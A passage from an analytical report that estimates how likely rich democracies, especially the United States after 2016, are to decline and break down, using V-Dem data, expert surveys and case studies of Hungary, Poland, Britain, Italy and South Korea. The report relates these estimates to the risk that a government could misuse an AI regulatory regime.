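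The finding on income is more troubling for anyone who relies on wealth, because it implies that being rich makes a decline less likely to start but doesn't help once it has begun. However, the second stage rests on only 352 country-years, and rich democracies that have begun to decline are unusual. With so few of them in the data, the analysis could miss a real benefit of wealth.

The 77 percent breakdown rate probably overstates the danger to a rich democracy for two other reasons. It includes coups, which usually end a democracy at once, and it includes many countries that started close to V-Dem's line at 0.5. An episode means a fall of at least 0.1, so any country that starts below 0.6 will cross that line if it has an episode. Sweden, at 0.89, would have to fall by 0.39 to reach it.

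Other counts seem to contradict this one, but they mostly answer different questions.

| Count | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 finished declines, 1900 to 2019 | 23% avoided breakdown |
| V-Dem | 49 finished declines, 1994 to 2023 | 16% avoided breakdown |
| V-Dem | Breakdowns, 1994 to 2023 | 54% later recovered |
| Brownlee and Miao | 30 declines, finished or not, 2000 to 2019 | 73% had not broken down by 2019 |

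The two V-Dem rows come from a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg. They call it a U-turn when a country breaks down and then returns to democracy after a short period of autocracy. The same record can look hopeless or encouraging depending on whether these recoveries are counted. Eight of the 49 democracies avoided breakdown. If 54 percent of the other 41 recovered, that adds 22, so 30 of the 49 (61 percent) ended up as democracies.

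Nord and Lindberg also report that 42 percent of all 64 declines that began in this period were followed by recovery, which would mean 27 recoveries, or 71 percent of the declines that had ended. Their two percentages don't quite match, and they warn that the many unfinished episodes make recent figures uncertain. Either way, most of the recent declines led to breakdown, and most of the countries that had finished declining were democratic again.

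V-Dem's figures also differ between versions. The 2025 brief counts only nine declining democracies that have avoided breakdown since 1900, while Boese and colleagues counted 19 over a slightly shorter period. By the newer count, 89 percent of finished declines ended in breakdown.

The estimated chance of breakdown also depends on how a decline is defined. Kaufman (2025), a working paper on backsliding, notes that studies of collapse ignore a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of it. Many of these would be too small or too recent to appear among V-Dem's finished episodes, so a forecaster who hears that a country is "backsliding" should not assume a 77 percent chance of breakdown.

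The inheritance risk includes temporary control, so the rate of breakdown matters more for an AI control regime than the rate of recovery. Recovery still shortens the misuse and may let the next government repair some of the damage.

### What happened in rich democracies

Neither Boese and colleagues nor V-Dem's brief gives a separate breakdown rate for rich, long-established democracies. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao argued that democracies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had faced less risk than people often suggest. Their argument is about how rarely these democracies fail, so we can learn little from it about what happens to one already in decline.

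The individual cases are too few to settle the question. Hungary broke down. South Korea declined from 2008 to 2016 and recovered without breaking down, and Poland also reversed its decline before breaking down. All three were rich, but none had 40 years of democracy when its decline began. The brief, published in January 2025, named the United States as another country that had avoided breakdown. Within a year, V-Dem's scores showed the country declining again, so a decline that appears to have ended may resume.

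The two stages can still serve as a check on the survival models. Boese and colleagues describe Western countries as fairly robust, with the United States as the exception. One decline in the hypothetical 520 country-years means that declines start at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. Multiplying this by 77 percent gives an annual risk of breakdown of about 0.15 percent.

That matches Brownlee and Miao's estimate for a democracy with an income of $20,000 and Treisman's American estimate without its age discount. The agreement is partly luck. If the true starting rate were at its upper bound of 0.9 percent, the result would be 0.7 percent. The declines that V-Dem has since recorded in Italy and the United Kingdom also raise the starting rate. But the 77 percent share of declines that end in breakdown is probably too high for countries that begin near the top of the index. If only a third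 of declines in rich democracies ended in breakdown, a starting rate of 0.5 percent would still give an annual risk of about 0.17 percent.

The 0.15 percent figure applies to a rich democracy picked at random in a normal year. Once such a democracy has begun to decline, a forecaster should instead estimate the chance that the decline ends in breakdown. That chance may be far higher than 0.15 percent a year, even if it is well below 77 percent over the whole episode.

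### How long recoveries last

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of treating a decline and the recovery that closely follows it as one episode, and traced such episodes back to 1900. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) used V-Dem data to argue that these recoveries are much less reassuring than they look.

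Their first objection is that many of the U-turns have little to do with democracy. Of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, 36 began and ended in countries that were not democracies, and two more began in democracies but ended in autocracies. A figure of nearly 70 percent also appears in this debate. It is the share of U-turns that returned a country to roughly its old score rather than a higher one, not the share of declines that countries reversed.

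Bianchi and colleagues then checked whether the U-turns that did restore democracy held the restored level for at least five years. Before 1994, 81.8 percent did, which implies nine of 11 cases. After that, only 10.5 percent did, or two of an implied 19. Those two, Mali and Malawi, ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

The test is demanding. A country can fall below the level it had regained and still be a democracy, so failing the test does not necessarily mean a second breakdown. Recoveries that finished after 2017 could not have lasted five years in data that stop in 2022. If the count treats them as failures, it makes recent recoveries look more fragile than they are. Mali and Malawi are among the world's poorest countries, so their later troubles are weak evidence about what would happen in Italy.

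Their explanation for why recoveries fail may apply to rich countries better than their numbers do. Leaders who weaken democracy leave behind laws and loyal officials that their successors struggle to remove. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but many of the institutions he wanted to reform were still full of his predecessor's appointees. Three years later he caused a constitutional crisis by replacing the prime minister with that predecessor.

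New leaders may also find that they like the powers they have inherited. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, had been imprisoned under the government he defeated in 2021. He began with reforms, such as abolishing the crime of insulting the president, but as economic problems continued, his government obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. A government that regains control of an AI monitoring system from an autocrat would be similarly tempted to keep any powers the autocrat had added.

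Democracies seem much more likely to recover when they stop a decline early. Nord and Lindberg found that in successful recoveries, the decline typically stopped within four years of its start and was reversed within six, roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Founders who want a control regime to survive a bad government would therefore gain most from safeguards that hold through the first term or two, while voters and courts still have a realistic chance of removing that government.

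## Measuring the decline in the United States since 2016

American democracy has declined twice since 2016, both times under President Donald Trump, with a partial recovery in between. The second decline has been much faster. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers checks on the executive as well as elections, fell further in 2025 than in all of Trump's first term.

| Point in time | Liberal Democracy Index |
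|---|---|
| Before Trump's first term | 0.85 |
| End of his first term | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 0.57 |

Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the United States consistently scored 0.80 or higher until Trump first took office in 2017, and has stayed below that mark since. In 2025 it ranked 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th.

Such a large drop in one year is very rare. Of the 25,464 yearly scores that V-Dem has for all countries since 1789, only 36 (0.14 percent) were down by more from the year before. The largest drop, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. In 2025, no other country's score fell half as much as that of the United States. The US score on the Electoral Democracy Index, which leaves out most of the checks on the executive, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, but only 163 yearly scores on that index (0.64 percent) were down by more.

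Measurement error is unlikely to explain the change. V-Dem's 68 percent range for the 2025 liberal score is 0.51 to 0.62. Even a range twice as wide would not reach the 2024 score of 0.75, though that score also has a margin of error.

The American score in 2025 was about the same as in 1965, but for different reasons. According to Nord and colleagues, the main problems in the 1960s were laws and practices that denied many citizens the vote and other rights, while in 2025 they were a president overreaching his powers and a government pressuring its critics.

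Nord and colleagues also compare the speed of the decline with that of declines in other countries. A fall of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. A country can remain a democracy for years after falling this far and still become an autocracy later. Hungary crossed V-Dem's line into autocracy in 2018, eight years after Orbán took office.

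### Which parts of the score fell

The separate scores that make up the index fell by very different amounts.

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 score | Lowest since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | More than 100 years ago |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | 1900 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 | Late 1960s |
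| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 | End of the Second World War |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 | Not given |

Legislative constraints fell mainly because Congress failed to supervise the president. Experts rate from 0 to 4 how likely Congress is to investigate illegal or unconstitutional acts by the executive. That rating fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and a similar rating for other oversight bodies fell from 3.2 to 1.4. During 2025 the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and the Republican majority did little to stop it. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. He also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at 17 or more agencies.

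Part of this decline could reverse quickly. A party that controls Congress often scrutinizes its own president less closely, and the opposition can hold hearings and issue subpoenas as soon as it has the votes. New inspectors general would take longer to appoint, and Congress would need the president's cooperation to get independent ones.

Judicial constraints fell much less than legislative ones. The courts were still ruling against Trump, but he was less willing to accept the result. He issued orders against law firms that had represented his political opponents, and four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the Constitution. The administration appealed, and in other cases it refused to follow court orders. When the Supreme Court later ruled against his tariffs, Trump imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

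The Supreme Court has also removed some limits on the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Nine in ten of the political scientists who answered the survey in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) considered the ruling a threat to democracy. Bright Line Watch is a group of scholars that has run surveys of political scientists about American democracy since 2017. The ruling matters for the design of an AI control regime in the United States because the usual way to insulate a regulator from the president was to make it an independent commission. In another case, the court ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, so at least the central bank keeps some protection.

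Legal professionals share the political scientists' concern. Bright Line Watch's *Our Work* summarizes a survey from February and March 2026 in which federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors reported that the rule of law had eroded significantly since Trump returned to office, including through politicized law enforcement.

The fall in freedom of expression began during the 2024 campaign, when Trump threatened to cancel broadcasters' licences over coverage he thought unfair. In office, his administration took over choosing which reporters could cover the president at close range, and the Defense Department told journalists to publish only information it had authorized. Trump sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* over their reporting, and the government used federal funding to force changes at universities. But mass protest was still possible, and about seven million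 people attended some 2,700 rallies against Trump on a single day in October 2025.

### Why the election scores could not fall in 2025

V-Dem's experts rate most aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores for those aspects in the United States still reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair.

Ratings of US elections had already fallen during Trump's first term on measures of voting irregularities, election violence, government intimidation and the independence of election officials. After losing the 2020 election, Trump pressed officials in Georgia to "find" votes, his allies filed dozens of lawsuits, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result.

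V-Dem's formula for the Electoral Democracy Index lets us estimate how much worse elections in the United States would have to get for the country to become an autocracy. The 2025 index of 0.74 implies a clean elections score of about 0.90, assuming that suffrage and elected officials each score 1. If nothing else changed, the clean elections score would have to fall to about 0.37 for the index to reach 0.5, the line for autocracy. If freedom of expression also fell, from 0.73 to 0.5, a clean elections score of about 0.56 would be enough. So the United States could cross the line without blatant election fraud, but only if both elections and free expression became much worse than in 2025.

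### Whether the United States is still a democracy

By V-Dem's scores, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 but remained an electoral democracy. Its Electoral Democracy Index had a 68 percent range of 0.69 to 0.79, well above 0.5, so the country was not in the grey zone.

Some prominent scholars disagree with that classification. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director and an author of the 2026 report, told the American broadcaster NPR before the midterm elections that the country had already become an "electoral autocracy", according to AlterNet's *Experts issue code red warning on US midterm elections*. V-Dem's published scores, which run only through 2025, do not support him. He may turn out to be right about 2026, but the 2025 data would have to be badly wrong for the country to have become an electoral autocracy by 2025.

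Other indices also show a decline, though most show a slower one. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) reports that the American score fell from 93 to 81 out of 100 over the two decades from 2005. A score of 81 still rates as "free", but it is five points below Mauritius's score for 2024. For July to mid-October 2026, Freedom House rated government accountability and media freedom as a "serious concern", its most worrying category, and elections as "under pressure", a milder one.

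The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that scores countries from 0 to 10, downgraded the United States from a "full" to a "flawed" democracy in its 2016 index, when the country's score fell from 8.05 to 7.98. It attributed the change to a long decline in public trust in government that began before Trump. The score was 7.85 in 2024, so this index shows very little of the decline that V-Dem recorded during Trump's first term.

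The *Global Democracy Report* (2026), published in September by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization in Stockholm, found that nearly half of its 30 indicators of American democracy had reached their lowest levels since 1975, including those for judicial independence, press freedom and the effectiveness of the legislature. But International IDEA takes much of its data from V-Dem, so its results are only partly independent of V-Dem's.

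Polity is the only one of these indices that puts the United States below its own threshold for democracy. Its researchers first did so for 2020, with the score of 5 that Treisman rejected. They restored the country to 8 for 2021, then lowered it to 0 from the day of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. They rated the president's authority as unlimited, largely because the Supreme Court had granted presidents broad immunity from prosecution in July 2024.

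That rating is even harder to defend than the one for 2020. It took effect before the new administration had done anything, and courts later blocked many of the administration's actions. Polity's perfect score for Hungary in 2018 is another reason to doubt its ratings. A forecaster can reasonably set aside Polity's recent American scores and record no breakdown, while noting that one index differs.

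### The 2026 midterm elections

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether voters could still punish Trump's party. *USA* (2026), published the day before the vote by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, described the electoral conditions as unfair. The United States had not invited international observers. The federal government had collected voter data, run error-prone checks on citizenship, tried to restrict postal voting and withdrawn support for election security. Local election officials faced threats, and armed agents had questioned voters.

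The fiercest dispute was over congressional districts, which states normally redraw once every ten years. In 2025, Texas Republicans redrew theirs early to gain five seats. California Democrats responded with their own new map, which voters approved, and other states followed. The Supreme Court then narrowed the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, allowing more aggressive redistricting. In Bright Line Watch's July survey, only 4 percent of political scientists said district boundaries did not favour one party.

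The administration also tried to gain more control over elections, which the Constitution leaves largely to the states. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter lists and sued the 24 that refused. In March 2025, Trump ordered new rules on proof of citizenship and postal voting without Congress's approval, though courts blocked many of them. In January 2026, the FBI searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, the centre of Trump's false claims about the 2020 election.

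Trump said he would accept a defeat only if he considered the elections "honest", and seven in ten Americans doubted that he would accept one (Walker 2026, *Poll*). Election specialists thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result (Rakich 2026, *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*).

The Republicans lost heavily in the 2026 midterms. In *The New York Times Magazine*, Emily Bazelon wrote that if the election was a test of American democracy, the country had passed. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* notes that polls had predicted the direction of the result but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Brechenmacher's *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health* (2026) calls the result a historic defeat and argues that attempts to manipulate the election had no chance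 against such widespread discontent.

The result is good evidence that the United States was still an electoral democracy in November 2026. Governments tilt elections mainly to avoid losing them, and this government lost. But a large defeat does not reveal how much the tilt helped. If unfair districts and voting rules were worth three percentage points to the governing party, it would still lose an election in which it trailed by eight points. It would win one in which it trailed by two, and the 2028 presidential election could easily be that close.

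According to Brechenmacher, the election was primarily about prices and the economy rather than defending democracy, and high fuel costs and the war with Iran had driven away parts of Trump's coalition. Corruption mattered too, since about six in ten voters thought he put his own interests above the country's. Roughly seven in ten said Congress was doing too little to check him.

Brechenmacher writes that decentralized elections, the lower courts and much of the press held firm, and that most attempts to prosecute Trump's opponents failed. But the election did not bring back the inspectors general, make the Justice Department less partisan or tighten the rules against presidential self-enrichment. Trump remains in office until January 2029, and many Republican voters now distrust elections. In July, only 25 percent of them told Bright Line Watch that American elections were free of widespread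 fraud, half the share in February 2025. Voters who distrust elections may be more willing to support a leader who refuses to accept defeat.

V-Dem's next scores will be the first to include ratings of an election held in Trump's second term. The heavy defeat may raise the American score, while the redistricting and threats to officials may lower it.

### What forecasters expect

Bright Line Watch regularly asks political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. By July 2026 it had recovered to 60. The July rating is close to those the experts recently gave Poland (63) and Mexico (60), and far below those for the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists again from 3 to 17 October, and reported a partial recovery and growing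 concern that the government would interfere in the midterms.

The most direct forecast of breakdown comes from the July survey of 568 political scientists. They chose which of four descriptions best fitted the United States at the time, then gave the probability that each would fit best in 2032.

| Description of the political system | Experts who chose it for July 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
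|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

On average, they saw a 35 percent chance that the country would not have free and fair elections in 2032. They also expected its rating that year to depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. They forecast a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican Trump has not endorsed wins, and 49 if a Republican he has endorsed wins.

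In December 2025, Bright Line Watch launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a set of 39 questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The questions cover specific events rather than breakdown itself. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had occurred. The forecasts below are for 2027 and 2028. The Metaculus figures date from August 2026 and the others from June and July, so all predate the midterms.

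| Event in 2027 or 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The White House directs agencies to target at least three prominent critics of the president | Metaculus 85%, AI systems 70% to 88% |
| A federal court holds part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling | Metaculus 75%, AI systems 73% to 93% |
| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opposition figure | 46% to 61% across all forecasters |
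| The president or another official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | Metaculus 45%, experts and AI systems 11% to 24% |
| The government suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court | 4% to 11% across all forecasters |

The AI systems are three automated forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, that have ranked near the top of Metaculus tournaments. In this table, the experts' forecasts include Bright Line Watch's correction for their past pessimism.

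Forecasters therefore expect Trump to keep pushing against legal limits, but think the most extreme steps are unlikely. They disagree most about defiance of the courts, which would also matter most to an AI control regime. If a president can tell officials to ignore a judge, legal limits on how the regime's powers are used may have little effect.

Low probabilities can also reflect missing information. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post within the period, although a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. Two of the AI systems found the filing, and Metaculus then recorded the event as having happened.

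### Whether the experts are too gloomy or the models too calm

At Treisman's V-Dem estimate of 0.07 percent a year for the United States, the risk of breakdown over six years would be about 0.4 percent. The political scientists' estimate of 35 percent is more than 80 times as high.

There is good reason to think the experts overstate the danger. Bright Line Watch's December 2024 study of their accuracy found that their past forecasts had been too pessimistic. It covered 69 events harmful to democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts for each. The experts may also have overreacted to the first months of Trump's second term, since their rating has risen by seven points from its low in April 2025. In July, 41 percent of them said the country had unfair elections and weak checks, but four months later the governing party suffered a historic election defeat.

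The experts' third description is also broader than V-Dem's definition of autocracy. Many of them applied it to a country that V-Dem still placed well above the line between autocracy and democracy, so the 35 percent includes outcomes that would not count as a breakdown. The fourth description, at 8 percent, is narrower than V-Dem's definition, because voters in an electoral autocracy can sometimes still remove the government.

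The decline is real even if experts are too pessimistic. Anyone can check that Trump dismissed the inspectors general, withheld money that Congress had approved, and sued newspapers. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators criticized the 2026 report for overstating the global decline, but V-Dem's steering committee singled out the American drop as the largest in the country's history.

The events of 2025 can hardly change the statistical models' estimates. A president who ignores Congress affects only one of the main predictors in Treisman's model, the country's own democracy score. In the Polity version, a two-point fall in that score raises the annual risk by only about 42 percent, which would turn a risk of 1 in 2,500 into roughly 1 in 1,800. The estimate would still be based almost entirely on the country's wealth and long democratic history.

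V-Dem dates the start of the current US decline episode to 2024, so the relevant risk is the chance that this episode ends in breakdown. No rich, old democracy has previously had such a large drop in a single year without a foreign invasion, which leaves no good comparison group.

The experts expect further decline mainly if a candidate endorsed by Trump wins the 2028 election, so a rough estimate can start there. If we assume a 40 percent chance of such a win, a 10 to 20 percent risk of breakdown by 2032 if it happens, and a 2 percent risk otherwise, the overall risk is about 5 to 9 percent, or roughly 1 to 1.5 percent a year. These inputs are guesses, and someone who trusts the courts and the states more could reasonably halve the result. Even then, the risk would be several times the 0.15 percent a year appropriate for a wealthy, established democracy in normal times.

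The inheritance risk is even higher, because a president can escape supervision without democracy breaking down. The US president came close to doing so in 2025. An AI control regime that relied on congressional oversight would have lost much of its supervision that year, even though the country was still a democracy.

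## Measuring the decline in Europe and other rich democracies

V-Dem's scores have also been falling in eight rich European countries: the United Kingdom and seven European Union members (Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia). Of the eight, only Hungary has become an autocracy. Poland's score also fell a long way, but it has since regained much of what it lost.

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index before the decline | Same index in 2025 | Electoral Democracy Index in 2025 |
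|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.77 (2009) | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Romania | 0.67 (2020) | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Greece | 0.77 (2019) | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Slovakia | 0.76 (2022) | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Italy | About 0.78 (2021) | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Slovenia | 0.71 to 0.76 (2022) | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| United Kingdom | 0.79 to 0.86 (2020) | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Croatia | 0.67 to 0.79 (2012) | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The starting scores for Hungary, Romania, Greece and Slovakia are their 2025 scores plus the falls that Nord and colleagues report. Nord and colleagues also rank countries by starting score and by size of fall, and these rankings narrow the starting score of each of the other four countries to a range.

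Starting every country in 2015 would be simpler, but it would leave out the first five years of Hungary's decline. The start year also matters for the United Kingdom. Its score has fallen since 2020, but the difference between 2015 and 2025 is not statistically significant.

### Hungary's breakdown

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a little over half the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party. It did so the following year. Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court and chose the new judges, cut the number of seats in parliament, redrew the districts, and put many important rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. Each step followed the legal procedure. Over the next decade, according to Nord and colleagues, the government also interfered with elections and severely restricted press freedom and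 access to information. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2020* described Hungary as the EU's first non-democratic member state.

Hungary's scores for 2025 are oddly uneven. It scored 0.67 on V-Dem's liberal component, not very far below the American 0.75, but only 0.42 on the Electoral Democracy Index, against 0.74 for the United States. Democracy therefore declined in different ways in the two countries. Hungary's remaining legal checks look respectable on paper, but its voters faced a captured media and an unfair election. An AI control regime that relied on judicial review alone could have come under the control of a government like Orbán's with its formal safeguards largely intact.

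These scores end in December 2025, before the parliamentary election of April 2026, in which Fidesz faced Péter Magyar's Tisza party. An opposition victory would be weaker evidence than in Mauritius that voters could have removed the government all along. Mauritius voted its government out the year after falling below V-Dem's line. Hungary had been below the line for eight years by the end of 2025, and Fidesz won another two-thirds majority during that time. A defeat after sixteen years in office would not prove that Fidesz could have lost in its twelfth year. Hungary therefore belongs in the count of breakdowns even if its democracy recovers fully.

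Recovery would also take more than a change of government. Any successor with less than two-thirds of the seats would have to govern under rules Fidesz wrote, alongside judges and officials it chose.

### Poland's recovery

Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority of seats in 2015 but never had the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws and concentrated on the courts. It put its own candidates on the Constitutional Tribunal, and in 2017 it gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges.

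By 2022 Poland's Liberal Democracy Index had dropped to about 0.41. Law and Justice then lost its majority in the 2023 election, and by 2025 the score had risen to 0.64. Of the ten countries that Nord and colleagues list as recovering from a decline, only Mauritius has gained more. Poland's Electoral Democracy Index was 0.77 in 2025, the same as Britain's.

Poland nevertheless remains below its 2015 level, and the courts are probably the main reason. Donald Tusk's government could begin to restore freedom of expression almost at once, but reforming the courts takes legislation, which the president can veto. The governing coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him. Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, was president until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, won with the party's support.

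The new government also faces a legal dilemma over the thousands of judges who owe their posts to the council that Law and Justice remade. If it simply dismissed them, it would be doing roughly what it had accused its opponents of doing to the judiciary, but if it kept them, the judiciary would remain partly captured. A government that inherited a politicized AI regulator would face the same choice about the regulator's staff.

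Hungary and Poland were both rich, young democracies in which a nationalist party won a parliamentary majority. The size of the majority is a plausible explanation for their different outcomes, since two-thirds of the seats let Fidesz change the election rules and the constitution in its first term. But with only two cases, it is hard to separate its effect from the other differences between the countries, including Poland's larger private media and how well each opposition cooperated.

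### Slovakia, Greece and the other smaller declines

Among these declines, Slovakia's most resembles the early years of Orbán's government. It began in 2023, when Robert Fico returned as prime minister. Nord and colleagues report that in 2024 his government took direct control of law enforcement, closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and effectively took over the public broadcasters. Slovakia's score fell by 0.19 in three years, while a fall of about that size took more than four years in Hungary. But Fico's narrow majority is well short of the three-fifths needed to amend the constitution, so he cannot rewrite it alone as Orbán did.

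Greece is more contested. V-Dem's scores for Greece began to fall in 2020 under Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, whom Nord and colleagues accuse of gradually weakening the rule of law and attacking media freedom. Greece quickly lost its status as a liberal democracy, though the decline seems to have paused in the past two years. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German liberal foundation, identifies three periods of decline, the first beginning in 2011. If this is correct, Greek democracy weakened under governments of both left and right, and one leader's ambitions are unlikely to be the cause.

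The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It promoted Greece to a "full democracy" for 2023, with a score of 8.14 out of 10, and rated Belgium and Italy as "flawed democracies", according to the Greek news outlet Protothema. V-Dem ranks Belgium 10th in the world for 2025 and Greece 52nd. The two indices measure somewhat different things, but the gap is wide enough that forecasters should treat the Greek decline as probable but not certain.

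Romania has fallen further than any country in the table except Hungary, and its Electoral Democracy Index of 0.60 is the closest to the line of any country still above it. In 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the result of the presidential election after accusations of Russian interference, and Romania held a new election in 2025. This case is the hardest to interpret because cancelling an election is an extreme step for a democracy, but a court took it and no incumbent used it to stay in power for good. Romania's score rose slightly after the second vote.

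The explanations for the measured declines are weakest for Slovenia and Croatia. Nord and colleagues name Slovenia among the worst offenders for media censorship over the past decade, and find that Croatia's laws have become less transparent and predictable. Croatia declined very slowly, taking more than ten years to pass the 0.1 threshold.

All five post-communist countries in the table started from a lower base than most of Western Europe. EIU's *Democracy Index 2015* rated no eastern European country a full democracy and described popular support for democracy there as surprisingly low. The declines in these five countries are therefore poor evidence about what happens to a democracy as old as Britain's.

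### The United Kingdom and Italy

Britain's decline is largely in freedom of expression, which Nord and colleagues say has fallen to its lowest levels in decades. Experts' ratings worsened for academic and cultural freedom and for media self-censorship. Checks on the executive have held up much better. Britain scored 0.90 on the liberal component in 2025, higher than Canada or Belgium.

V-Dem's data no longer class the United Kingdom as a liberal democracy, while Italy still qualifies despite a lower overall score, because V-Dem also sets separate minimum ratings for access to justice and for transparent, predictable laws. Britain easily meets the other requirements, so it must fall short on at least one of these two. International IDEA's *United Kingdom* suggests that access to justice is the weaker area. It records significant declines in access to justice and freedom of expression between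 2019 and 2024, though it still places the country in the top quarter of the world on almost every factor.

V-Dem's score for Britain is considerably uncertain. The 68 percent range for the country's Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 runs from about 0.64 to 0.74, and a 95 percent range would reach roughly 0.80, which overlaps with the possible scores for 2020. Freedom House's *United Kingdom*, a source more independent of V-Dem than International IDEA is, gives the country 92 points out of 100, unchanged from the year before.

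Self-censorship is also hard to check from outside, so a rating of how freely British academics feel able to speak depends almost entirely on experts' impressions. If experts have become gloomier, as Little and Meng suspect, that would most likely affect ratings like these. Britain's decline is probably real but small, and it does not involve a government making itself hard to remove.

The evidence for Italy is somewhat stronger. V-Dem's four dissenting investigators, who compare 2015 with 2025 and allow for uncertainty, mark Italy among the countries with a clear fall but do not mark Britain. Italy's 68 percent range for 2025 is 0.59 to 0.69, and even the 95 percent range stops at about 0.75, a little below its score of about 0.78 in 2021. (The earlier score has its own margin of error, so this is not a formal test.)

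Italy's ratings worsened on several measures, including media self-censorship and pro-government media bias. The scores first fell in 2022, the year Giorgia Meloni became prime minister. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, also describes a slow erosion of the rule of law and civic space since then, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

However, some of Italy's media problems come from the media market rather than the government. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Italy 2026* (2026) rates the overall risk to media pluralism at 51 percent, or "medium-high". The risk is greatest for the plurality of the media market, at 69 percent, and lower for political independence, at 48 percent. A concentrated media market makes it easier for a leader to control the news, but it can exist for decades without any leader doing so.

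### Where democracy has not declined

These cases can give the impression that democracy is failing all over Western Europe. It isn't. V-Dem's data show no current decline, and no significant change since 2015 on the Liberal Democracy Index, in any of these twelve countries:

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | France | 0.80 |
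| Sweden | 0.85 | Belgium | 0.79 |
| Norway | 0.85 | Germany | 0.78 |
| Switzerland | 0.84 | Luxembourg | 0.78 |
| Ireland | 0.82 | Netherlands | 0.77 |
| Finland | 0.81 | Austria | 0.76 |

The same is true of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Taiwan. V-Dem's steering committee notes that most countries worldwide were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) is even more reassuring. It reports that scores stabilized in 2025 after eight years of decline, with the United States as the "glaring exception", and that full democracies are extremely stable.

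A few other rich countries have become less democratic but don't yet qualify as declining. Spain and Iceland have lost between 0.05 and 0.1 on the Electoral Democracy Index. Portugal and Cyprus have lost at least 0.075, which puts them on V-Dem's annual list of likely decliners. Four of the seven countries on the first list, published in 2025, qualified as declining a year later, including Slovakia and Slovenia. Portugal has been democratic since the mid-1970s, so it would be another old democracy in decline if it followed them.

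### South Korea's martial law

South Korea provides a sharper test than the slow European declines. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Within about two and a half hours, 190 of the 300 members had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidential election in June.

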